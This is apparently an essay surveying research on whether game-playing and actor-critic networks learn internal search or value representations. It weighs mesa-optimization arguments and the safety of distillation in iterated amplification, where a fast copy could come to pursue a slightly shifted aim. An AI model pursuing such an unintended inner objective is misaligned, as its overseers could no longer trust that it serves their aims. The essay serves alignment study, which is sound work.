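In the comments, one participant answered that training favours brevity in another way. Behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of parameter space, so training from a random starting point is more likely to land on one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, which is different from having a short description. They did not reach agreement, and neither had evidence from a network trained on search.

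The two camps disagree less about running time than they appear to. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on computation to favour rules worked out during training over search at the moment of choice. They conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The camps still differ on how much the limit on computation constrains a network in practice.

Vendrov also limits the conclusion to search, meaning evaluating several candidates and returning the best. A thermostat evaluates no candidates, but it compares the actual temperature with a desired one and acts on the difference. Gradient descent might well favour that kind of control, including control that uses internal representations of outcomes. A game-playing policy could steer toward positions it rates highly without listing its alternatives, and if the rating caused the choice, this would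 be *value in use*. So showing that a network does not search would leave open whether it aims at anything.

### Solving a problem and remembering solutions

The sceptical case is clearer with a distinction, borrowed from Bayesian statistics, between direct and amortized optimizers. A *direct* optimizer, such as MCTS, works on each problem as it arrives, and can usually find a better answer with more computation. An *amortized* optimizer learns from a set of solved problems a function that maps each problem straight to a solution. Producing the solved problems takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes very little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. AlphaZero combines the two, since its search is direct and its policy head amortizes the results.

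Direct and amortized optimizers should behave differently in unfamiliar positions. A direct optimizer still optimizes its objective, and may play a move unlike any it has played before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from earlier solutions, so its answer is only as good as that generalization. On this account, the policy head only caches the search's output.

However, calling the policy head amortized describes only how it was trained, not how it works internally. The best way to map positions to solutions might be to solve part of the problem each time the network runs, and training for amortization would then have produced a direct optimizer inside the network. To rule this out, the sceptic must also assume that a fixed stack of layers without loops has too little capacity for search. This is somewhat plausible, but such networks do amortize a great deal of computation. Jang (2026),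 in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, finds it "very mysterious" that ten layers can amortize a simulation reaching so far into the game. Ten layers cannot try hundreds of lines of play one after another, so the network must be using some shortcut, and the dispute is over what that shortcut is.

Chess endgame tables show that a policy can retain nothing of the process that produced it. Programmers worked backwards from positions where the game is over to find the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces, apart from a few special cases such as those involving castling. A program that consults these tables plays those positions perfectly, although the computation that filled the tables ended long ago and they contain no general ideas about chess, such as king safety. Perfect play therefore does not prove that a policy searches internally.

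The example is less decisive about objectives. For each position, endgame tables commonly store a result or the distance to some goal, such as checkmate. The program looks up the positions one move ahead and picks the best, so it still chooses moves by evaluating outcomes, even though it no longer searches. A table of best moves alone would contain no evaluation of outcomes. Both kinds of table need an entry for every or nearly every position. The seven-piece tables take up many terabytes, and no network could hold their equivalent for a full board of 32 pieces. The tables show what is possible with unlimited storage, whereas the compression argument is about learners with limited storage.

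In a stronger version of the example, training continues until play is perfect. If training rewards only the learner's choices, it does nothing to preserve knowledge that never affects a choice, so the learner could then lose most of its understanding of the game. Real training stops well before that point, so a network may retain machinery that a perfect policy would not need.

### How varied the positions are, and how much the network can do

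Much of the disagreement depends on how varied the positions are relative to what the network can store and how many steps it can compute. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions. Even a small network can learn them, or the few rules that cover them, so it gains nothing from searching.

The other extreme is a game with no patterns. Each game begins with a new random string of letters. Two players take turns adding an A or a B, and after each turn a cryptographic scrambling function replaces the whole string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Similar strings scramble into unrelated ones, so experience with one game is useless in the next, but a search through all 1,024 sequences of choices still plays perfectly. A network can't memorise the answers, because the supply of starting strings is practically endless. It can imitate the search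 only by carrying out an equivalent computation, with ten scramblings in succession along each line. Search is therefore the only good solution available to a network with enough layers, and a network with too few will fail to imitate the search at all.

Even if a network has enough layers to run a search, training might not teach it to do so. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, a problem they call reachability. In the scrambling game, for example, half a search would predict the winner no better than chance.

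Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few exploitable regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes. On these tasks, a network has no shortcuts to give up, so it loses little by searching, and the preference for simplicity could lead it to do so. Such tasks are close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a diverse environment. On both accounts, a network may search if it has enough computation and the task has few patterns to exploit, but will probably use rules of thumb if patterns cover much of the task.

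Chess and Go have both features. Much of positional judgement relies on patterns that recur from game to game, but a tactical combination may work or fail because of one pawn on the far side of the board. Those few moves are more like the scrambling example. One might therefore expect a network to rely on patterns most of the time and to do some short calculation when patterns aren't enough to choose a move.

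### Search within a single pass

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues for a mixture of this kind. AlphaZero's network is feed-forward, so a position passes through its layers only once. It is also residual, so each layer adds its results to a running record that later layers can use. Some layers could use this record to represent the consequences of a few candidate moves, and later layers could compare them. This would be a search of limited depth, with different rules of thumb at different layers.

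The post also describes the obstacles. MCTS repeats the same operation many times, but a feed-forward network cannot send its data back through the same layer, so it needs a separate copy of the operation for each repetition. A network that used its n layers for n steps of MCTS would probably play worse than one that used them for good heuristics. The post compares the likely result to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits formed through years of slow calculation, perhaps with a little actual calculation added. In networks, the amount of such calculation should grow gradually with size and training, with no sharp point at which search begins.

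The obstacle is smaller for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose reply Vendrov added to the post, argued that search is recursive, because a plan breaks down into smaller problems that the same routine can solve. A recurrent network can store that routine once and reuse it. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect that networks are more likely to become mesa-optimizers if they can save and recall intermediate results. So an argument that works for a recurrent agent may not work for AlphaZero's network.

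Some of the dispute is only about what "search" means. In the comments on the post, Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but thought it might fail on unfamiliar inputs in ways similar to a search, because it had learned to imitate one. Another participant was certain that it does search. The two then agreed that they probably meant different things by the word. Vendrov meant a process that behaves, especially outside its training data, as if it were going through candidate solutions.

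### What amplification schemes need from distillation

The answer matters for iterated amplification and distillation, Paul Christiano's proposal for building AI systems that share their operators' aims. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) uses AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which search amplifies the network, as a model for the proposal. The proposal keeps the loop but replaces the tree search. For example, a question-answering system could break a hard question into parts, answer each part with a separate call to itself, and combine the answers. A fast copy then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round calls that copy. If neither amplification nor distillation changes what the system is trying to do, many rounds could produce a very capable system with its original aims.

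The fast copy thus has to keep the aims of the slow process. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's post, called making the distillation step safe the hardest challenge of the approach, because an arbitrary step of supervised learning isn't guaranteed to be safe. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to work on adversarial training, verification and transparency. Ofer accepted that these might help, but doubted that a system built under these restrictions could compete with systems built without them.

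AlphaGo Zero can tolerate unfaithful distillation better than Christiano's scheme can. If its network kept the good moves but lost all connection with winning, the next search would still score finished games by the rules, which would put the objective back into the training data. Christiano's scheme splits up questions and has no such final score. If the copies' aims have shifted, the next slow process is still built from those copies. The commenter Charlie Steiner remarked that in Go someone eventually wins, which keeps the network tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general.

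*Same behaviour* on familiar questions would not be enough for such a scheme, because the copy may face new questions in each round. A copy that had only cached earlier answers might answer these badly, while one with its own objective might answer them competently but in pursuit of a slightly different aim, which could be worse. Vendrov tentatively suggests that, at equal capability, search processes are more likely than control processes to fail catastrophically in new situations. If so, a copy without inner search might be the safer component even if it were less reliable at its task.

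### What each side should expect to find

If training on chess or Go does lead networks to search, a trained policy should represent possible future positions, and changing those representations should change its move. It should also adapt well to a new goal, such as that of a helpmate, a chess puzzle in which the two sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. Habits of good play are often misleading in helpmates, but working out consequences is still useful, so a network that searches should learn them with little extra training. The test is imperfect because a network that knows how the pieces move would learn faster whether or not it searches.

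*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, by contrast, predicts that networks trained on chess, mazes or the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will not solve them by applying one procedure over and over. It also predicts that a language model asked for a chess move and then a Go move will use different internal mechanisms for each, although a single tree search could serve both. The sceptics disagree about mazes, where Vendrov allows that a network might learn to search.

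Finding a little look-ahead would not decide between these views, since the mixed account also predicts some. Researchers have since reported look-ahead in a chess network and planning in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so it is now more important to know how far ahead such networks calculate and how often the calculation overrides stored patterns. The kinds of mistakes a policy makes should help distinguish the views. A policy that relies on stored patterns should fail mainly in unfamiliar kinds of position, even when the win is only two moves away. One that relies on an inner search should handle unfamiliar positions when the winning line is short, and fail when the line is longer than its layers can follow.

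## How much of the search's judgement is left when the search is switched off?

A program can play without its search by running the network once per turn and choosing the most probable move. If it still plays nearly as well, that supports the claim of *same behaviour*, because a policy that departed from the search's choices at critical moments would lose games.

### Playing on the policy alone

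The Elo scale measures players' strength relative to each other, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament of Go programs in which AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while its network alone reached 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015. Extra thinking time accounts for some of the gap between the network and the full program. The network learned from much shorter searches, about 0.4 seconds each in AlphaGo Zero's first training run, so even a perfect copy of them would probably have fallen short of 5,185.

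In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimate that its network alone, without search, plays at the level of a top-100 European player, and that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches with 4,096 tries per move. However, an opponent they trained to exploit the network beats it almost every time when it plays without search.

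There are more measurements for chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rates AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, with and without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a newer Leela network, Leela-CF, on a scale tied to the first paper's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates a network trained with limited computing power on a separate scale.

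| Network | Policy head alone | Value head, one move ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2020 version) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 tries) |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82 network) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 tries) |
| Leela-CF | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |
| Limited-compute network | 1,658 | – | 3,251 (100,000 tries) |

Search adds 566 points to Leela and 693 to AlphaZero, even at 400 tries per move. The limited-compute network gains almost 1,600 points, but the gains shrink as the number of tries grows. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tries added only 137 points.

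In the value-head column, the program runs the value head on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best position for itself. This player beats the policy head in all three networks, by 92 to 215 points. It has an advantage because it runs the network 20 or 30 times per turn, in effect searching one move deep. Still, its lead means that the value head's estimate of the position after a move is often a better guide than the probability the policy head gave that move.

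Ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' own best network was rated 2,895 against humans on the chess site Lichess but 2,299 in their tournament of programs. Jenner and colleagues (2024) give a Lichess rating of over 2,600 for a Leela policy network, but that doesn't show it is stronger than Leela-CF. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), whose title refers to Leela-CF's policy, reports five wins for it against a human rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer "master" because nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which would be needed to settle a claim to grandmaster strength.

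### Where the policy falls short

Miłosz and colleagues argue that a network that will play without search should not be trained to imitate one. The share of visits a search gives each move is only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance. For example, a sacrifice that needs four exact follow-up moves may suit a program that searches again on each turn but be too risky for one that doesn't. The training positions also come from games between players that search, and a weaker player reaches other kinds of positions.

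They corrected both mismatches by training Leela-CF further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding results and penalising large departures from the original policy. After 2,000 training steps, the best version gained about 17 Elo (±8). A longer run might gain more, but so far the mismatches account for little of the several hundred Elo that search adds.

Forced checkmates show more clearly what is missing. Using puzzles mostly taken from *Tracing the Thought*, Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the original Leela-CF policy chose a correct move at every step. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but this doesn't fully explain the decline. If the rest of a puzzle after a correct first move is as easy as an ordinary mate one move shorter,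 the policy finds the first move about 99% of the time in mates in two, 94% in three, 83% in four and 75% in five. So it reproduces the search's judgement almost perfectly on short lines and does steadily worse as the win gets further away.

In a larger set of 100,000 tactical puzzles, the policy's top move was wrong in about 3% of positions, and in 71% of those the right move ranked second. The policy's probabilities therefore hold more of the search's judgement than its top move does, which modestly supports *value in the outputs*. In some of these positions, the value head's estimate also barely reflects the win, as a later section describes. However, puzzle scores are a poor measure of general strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo.

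### Teaching values or teaching moves

Ruoss and colleagues built their own networks to find out how much of a search a single network can learn. They also compared training targets, which bears on whether a network learns more from values than from moves. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a top chess engine with its own kind of search, for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the percentage chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion move values for about 530 million positions.

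They then trained networks on three targets. The first network predicted Stockfish's winning percentage for a given move in a given position, and chose a move by comparing its predictions for all the legal moves. The second predicted Stockfish's winning percentage for a position alone, and chose by comparing its predictions for the positions that the legal moves led to. The third learned only which move Stockfish rated best, and played the move to which it gave the highest probability. The table compares the three on data from one million games, and the final column adds a control in which each network saw 40 million examples.

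| Target | Puzzles solved | Match with Stockfish's best move | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on move values was stronger because one million games yield about 30 times as many move values as position values. When the two value-trained networks are trained on equal numbers of examples, they are equally strong. Both are still about 250 rating points stronger than the network trained on chosen moves, which gives them an expected score of about 81% against it.

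Training on values produced better players, but not necessarily because values teach a network more. The value-trained players run the network once for every legal move, while the move-trained player runs it once per turn. Some of the 250 points may come from this extra computation, and from looking one move ahead, which position values require. A fairer comparison would train another network to reproduce the value-based player's choices in a single pass. The move-trained network also had an unusually poor target, which didn't grade the alternative moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, though they didn't test this. AlphaZero's visit shares do grade the alternatives, so its policy head may lose less than the move-trained network did. Training on values also isn't always better, since Guo and colleagues found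 the reverse in four of seven Atari games.

Comparing how the networks rank moves is more informative. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well each network's ordering of all the legal moves matched Stockfish's, using a correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The network trained on chosen moves scored 0.116, which means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 56% of pairs of moves correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked Stockfish's top move out of about 30 in 57% of positions, but its probabilities contained almost no information about how the other moves compared. The network trained on move values scored 0.259, or about 63% of pairs. That is still low for a good player, perhaps because many moves in a position are about equally good or bad, so small errors reverse their order.

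The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned move values from all 10 million games. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. In the tournament, the network was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. Memorization cannot explain the network's results, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. Much of Stockfish's judgement fits into a network without search, but the gap of about 400 rating points is substantial.

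These value-based players are built to choose moves by their estimated outcomes, so *value in use* holds from the start, but the estimates can still be wrong. When Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows at the start, its Lichess rating was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in standard chess. Ratings in the two games aren't strictly comparable, and the test had no searching program as a control. But a drop of about 500 points suggests that the estimates became much worse in unfamiliar positions while the rule for choosing moves stayed the same.

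A different failure came from the labels, because Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. In one game the network passed over a mate in three for a mate in five, and in other won positions it switched between winning plans until it risked a draw. Its training gave it no reason to prefer a shorter or longer win, though an observer might have concluded that it preferred long games. To prevent such draws, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once the network rated all five above 99%. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from search in games that were already won.

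### When the two outputs disagree

Nobody knows the true result of most chess positions, so errors in a value head are hard to count. Grupen and colleagues avoided this problem by training AlphaZero on three solved games: ordinary tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four.

The error here is the squared difference between the value head's prediction and the true result, so predicting a certain loss in a won position gives an error of 4. Predictions lie between −1 and +1, so an error above 1 means the prediction had the wrong sign, since the error in a drawn position can't exceed 1. Errors above 3, which are confident predictions of the opposite result, occurred in about 4% of tic-tac-toe positions. In positions that training had covered poorly, the average error was 1.44, which is worse than the error of at most 1 from predicting a draw everywhere.

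The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so Grupen and colleagues concentrated on endgames. To reach unusual ones, they had the trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always making the move its search rated least probable. They found 10,241 endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four where the value head's error was above 1. The errors averaged 2.63 and 2.36 respectively, but these averages don't measure the value head's general accuracy because they include only positions it had misjudged. The counts do show that such positions are plentiful in both games and easy to find by playing the least probable moves.

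Part of the remedy is to let the value head choose some of the moves in training games. If its estimates are poor, the program makes poor moves, reaches new positions and learns from the results. The other part uses symmetry to find inconsistencies in the value head's estimates. Rotating or reflecting a board leaves its value unchanged, and swapping the two players' pieces reverses it. The method generates these variants of each training position and adds to the training data the one whose predicted value differs most from that of the original.

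In tic-tac-toe, the remedy cut the error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64 and left only 0.6% of all positions with an error above 3. On the positions collected from the larger games, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 and from 2.36 to 1.29. These last two reductions probably overstate the benefit of the remedy. Some of AlphaZero's errors arise by chance in a particular training run, so any retrained network would do better on positions chosen because the first network had failed on them. With the remedy, the program learned 4×4 tic-tac-toe as quickly as before and Connect Four faster.

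### A problem with the measure of disagreement

The most prominent result, a reduction of up to 76% in the disagreement between policy and value, depends on how Grupen and colleagues define disagreement. Their second policy gives each move the probability

π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ_b exp(v(b)),

where v(a) is the value head's estimate of the position after move a, taken here from the mover's point of view. This formula is called a softmax. The disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π_p, π_v), where π_p is the program's ordinary policy. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. As the paper defines π_p, it is the search's visit shares and not the output of the policy head, although the discussion treats the result as a property of the network.

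Values lie between −1 and +1, so the softmax can make the best move at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst, and it spreads probability over bad moves even when the values are exactly right. In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, the correct values are +1 for the winning square, 0 for the block and −1 for each of the three losing squares. The softmax gives the winning square 56%, the block 21% and each losing square about 8%. A policy that always takes the win agrees completely with the values, yet it scores 0.57 nats of disagreement. To score zero, it would have to copy the softmax and miss the win 44% of the time. With one winning move and eight losing ones, the softmax gives the winning move only 48%, and a policy that always plays it scores 0.73 nats.

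Ties between moves add to the problem. If four moves are equally good and the policy puts all its probability on one of them, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. That is close to the average of 1.41 that Grupen and colleagues report for the 4×4 positions, so an average of that size doesn't by itself show that policy and value conflict.

The measure responds to real contradictions. If the value head rated the winning square as a loss and the other squares correctly, the score in our position would rise from 0.57 to 1.9. But the measure cannot detect the most striking contradiction in the study, where the policy picks the winning move while the value head predicts a loss. This is because that prediction is for the current position, and the formula uses only the values of the positions one move later.

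These flaws affect the interpretation of one experiment in particular. Grupen and colleagues also trained AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that training covered every position of tic-tac-toe many times. The value head made almost no large errors, yet the disagreement score was higher than for ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The result may come largely from the formula, though, because a decisive policy and an accurate value head score well above zero even when they agree about every move. The 76% reduction, from 1.41 to 0.33, is also ambiguous, because the score falls both when the values come to favour the policy's move and when the policy becomes less decisive.

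The findings that rest on the true results of positions are unaffected. These include the value head's confident errors, their reduction by the remedy, and the individual cases of a winning move paired with a predicted loss. The loss function still has no term that ties the two outputs together. How often the policy and value heads favour different moves remains unknown. This could be measured as the share of positions in which the policy head's first choice has a lower estimated value than some other legal move. That share would be zero under perfect agreement, regardless of how many legal moves there were or how many of them tied.

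## Does an actor represent the return its critic estimates?

Very little of what the critic in an actor-critic method has learned reaches the actor, even though the critic's estimates enter every update to the actor. So an actor may not be more likely than a distilled policy to take on the objective, although AlphaZero's training rule has no such link.

### One number per action

For each action taken, the actor receives a single number, an estimate of the advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the average direction in which training moves the actor's parameters as

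1/(1 − γ) · E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)].

Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of action a in state s, A(s, a) is the advantage, and E is an average over the states and actions the actor encounters. A(s, a) does not distinguish an advantage that comes from an immediate reward from one that comes from the critic's estimate of the next position. The +0.7 for the winning square in the first section's tic-tac-toe position came from an immediate reward of 1. With no discounting, a reward of 0 followed by a position that the critic values at 1 would also give +0.7, and the actor would change in the same way.

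Different reward functions can even produce the same advantages everywhere. Suppose Φ is any function of state that equals zero at the end of an episode, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to every reward. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, so every return from s changes by −Φ(s), whichever action comes first. The advantages therefore don't change, and an actor trained on exact advantages would be the same under either reward function.

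The general level of the critic's predictions can also cancel out of the actor's average update. Suppose an actor chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the critic predicts 0.5, the average update to the rewarded action's score is 0.25. If it predicts 10, the average is still 0.25, although the individual updates are far larger and noisier. This cancellation requires that the prediction not depend on the action the actor sampled (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*). It also requires the method to use the rewards that actually followed. If the method instead uses the critic's estimate of the next state, as δ does, errors in that estimate affect the actor.

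### A running sum of advantages

The effect of many updates is easiest to follow when the actor is a table with a separate score for every action in every state, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Natural policy gradient is a form of training that measures the size of a step by how much it changes these probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that, for such a table, each step multiplies π(a) by

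exp(η · A(a) / (1 − γ))

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where η is the step size. Taking logarithms and adding up T steps gives the log-odds of two actions:

log[π_T(a) / π_T(b)] = log[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + η/(1 − γ) · Σ [A_t(a) − A_t(b)].

The log-odds equal their starting value plus a running sum of advantage gaps. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the sum is 1. If the two actions also start out equally likely, three different histories lead to the same policy.

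| History of the advantage gap, a minus b | Sum | Final probability of a | Better action at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 for 100 steps | 2 | 88% | a, slightly |
| +0.5 for 4 steps | 2 | 88% | a, clearly |
| +0.3 for 10 steps, then −0.1 for 10 steps | 2 | 88% | b |

The third history can occur when action b leads to situations that the actor handles badly at first and later learns to handle well. The critic's current estimates then favour b, while the actor still chooses a seven times as often. Another 20 steps at the same gap would make the two equally likely, and the paper proves that the method approaches the best achievable return in the long run. Until then, the probabilities depend on both the size of a gap and how long it lasted, so nobody can recover the critic's current estimates from them. Decoding the probabilities also requires knowing the starting policy, as it does for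 search-derived targets.

Ordinary gradient ascent also weights each action's advantage by how often the actor visits the state and by how probable the action already is. If two states have the same advantages but the actor visits one a tenth as often, the policy there initially changes a tenth as fast, and its action probabilities make the choice look less important than in the other state.

Strictly, these formulas apply only to tables. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of state and action, so a natural gradient step can add only the closest fit to the advantages that its parameters can produce. A change made for one state also affects others. A table of running sums is only a cache in the sense of the first section. If an actor has anything more general, it comes from the network sharing parameters between states.

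### When probabilities do give the gaps

Some methods add a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random, weighted by a temperature τ. This is entropy-regularised training, and its exact optimum has a simple form, which Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) state in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*:

log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) / τ.

V is the same for every action, so it drops out when one subtracts the equation for b from the equation for a:

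Q(a) − Q(b) = τ · [log π(a) − log π(b)].

With Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Multiplying the difference between the logarithms of the first two by the temperature gives 0.5, the correct gap between their Q-values. Someone who assumed a temperature of 1 would infer gaps twice as large. Like a search-derived target, the probabilities determine these gaps but not V. V could be calculated if we also knew, for example, that the first action ends the episode with a reward of 1. It would then be 1 − 0.5 · log 0.665, or about 1.2, which is higher than the best Q-value because V includes the bonus for randomness.

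Here *value in the outputs* follows from the derivation and doesn't require a record of the starting policy. But it holds only at the optimum, and the Q-values include all later randomness bonuses as well as the reward. It also isn't evidence for *value inside*, since a lookup table could satisfy the same equation.

A related formula applies to language models when training penalises them for moving away from a reference model. At the optimum, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The change in log-probability should then indicate the reward. Xu and colleagues included this estimate of reward in a comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At each paragraph break, a model wrote four candidate continuations, and the procedure kept the one whose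 log-probability had risen most between the base model and the trained one. Accuracy averaged 63.5% over three models, compared with 66.1% for keeping a candidate at random. The result shows that the formula can be a poor guide to a real model's outputs, but it doesn't contradict the formula, because real training stops short of the optimum and need not match the assumed objective.

### Choosing an action and predicting a return

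An actor may not need an estimate of return. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue that the best internal representation for choosing actions generally differs from the best one for predicting value. They define the best representation as the one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct internal states.

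Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. Levels of the task differ in their part specifications and in the number and order of parts. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, then accepts or rejects that part. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

Suppose that five parts are waiting, each correct decision earns 1, and there is no discounting. A perfect inspector needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", while a perfect critic has to track how many parts are left. With three parts left, the value is 3 whether the current part is good or defective, although the correct actions are opposite. A good first part and a good last part require the same action, although their values are 5 and 1, so the inspector's states don't encode how many parts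 remain. An actor with access only to the critic's states could not recognise a defect, and its best policy would be to reject every part so that the episode didn't end early.

This proves that an actor can be perfect without representing return. Trained actors may still represent it, because ordinary training does not force a network to use as few internal states as possible. In many tasks, the same facts are also useful for both estimating return and choosing actions. In a game with enemies, for instance, how close they are affects both the likely score and the best move.

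### Shared and separate networks

Garcin and colleagues measured what trained networks retain, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game with three methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method. In one version the actor and critic shared all their layers except the final outputs, and in the other they had separate networks. The researchers then estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They measured value as the return the agent went on to collect. The table shows how the results for PPO with separate networks differ from those for the shared version.

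| Information in the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Future return | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Which action came between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The last three rows fit the assembly-line argument, since the actor specialised in actions and the critic in levels and in how situations follow one another. The first row does not seem to fit, because the separate actor carried more information about return than the shared network, even though the shared network was trained to predict value and the separate actor was not.

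The separate actor's representation held more value information mainly because its observations did. Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in each actor's representation by the amount available in its observations and got 89% for the shared network and 90% for the separate one, so the two extracted it about equally well. They attribute the difference in observations to the critic. PPO computes advantages partly from the critic's later estimates, which appears to steer the actor toward situations that are informative about return.

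A representation can never contain more information about the return than the observation it came from, so a network that copied its whole input would score 100% without estimating anything. A share of 90% is therefore not strong evidence for *value inside* by itself. The separate actor did not copy its whole input, since it kept only 52% of the available information about which level it was in. It discarded some information and kept what bears on return, which suggests *value inside*, but it may have kept those features only because they also determine the right action.

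Giving the actor more value information did not reliably help. Adding a training objective that arranges the actor's representation by differences in value generally lowered scores, but phasic policy gradient, which regularly trains the actor's network to predict value on large and varied batches, outperformed PPO. Garcin and colleagues conclude that an actor benefits from information that carries over between levels, and that whether that information concerns value matters less.

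### Why a shared trunk settles little

When an actor and a critic share layers, the actor's output can use whatever the critic's output uses to predict return. It may not use that information, as the first section explained, or it may use it in a way that has no effect on the policy. The final layer gives each action a score, and only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Suppose one internal quantity encodes expected return and rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If the scores for "accept" and "reject" both give it a weight of 2, both rise by 1.4 and the policy stays the same. If the weights are 2 for "accept" and 1 for "reject", the log-odds shift by 0.7 toward "accept".

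A researcher can check these weights directly, but this covers only the last step, and the quantity may also affect the action through intermediate layers. A fuller test, described in the first section, is to change the internal estimate and observe the action. Measuring mutual information can't replace that test, because the result would be the same for both pairs of weights.

An untrained network is another useful control. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to pick up objects, using an actor and critic that shared layers. When they plotted the activity of the shared layers, situations with similar immediate rewards lay close together. But they found a similar arrangement in a network with random weights if its input came from a separate model already trained to compress camera images. An untrained network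 that received the raw images did not show this arrangement. So at least some of the structure that looked like knowledge of reward was already present in the input.

### Expected reward inside language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning offer a cleaner case, because many are trained without a critic. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it and gives a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward, rather than a critic's prediction, from the reward for each answer. No part of this training explicitly requires the model to represent its expected reward.

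Choi and colleagues found that an actor represents the return well enough for a probe to replace the critic. They trained a linear probe to predict the average reward of the model's other answers to the same question, using the model's activity at the end of the question and at the end of its reasoning, along with measures of its uncertainty about each word. They then used the probe's prediction as the baseline in training. A baseline must not depend on the answer it is applied to, so they sampled two answers per question and predicted the baseline for each from the model's activity while producing the other.

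On seven mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, from 25.8 to 50.1. PPO with a separate critic as large as the model reached 49.3. A variant that predicted each answer's baseline from its own activity reached 40.7. In a separate comparison across four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, the probe was often more accurate than a full-size critic trained on the same answers. This comparison somewhat favoured the probe, because the critic was not given the model's reasoning.

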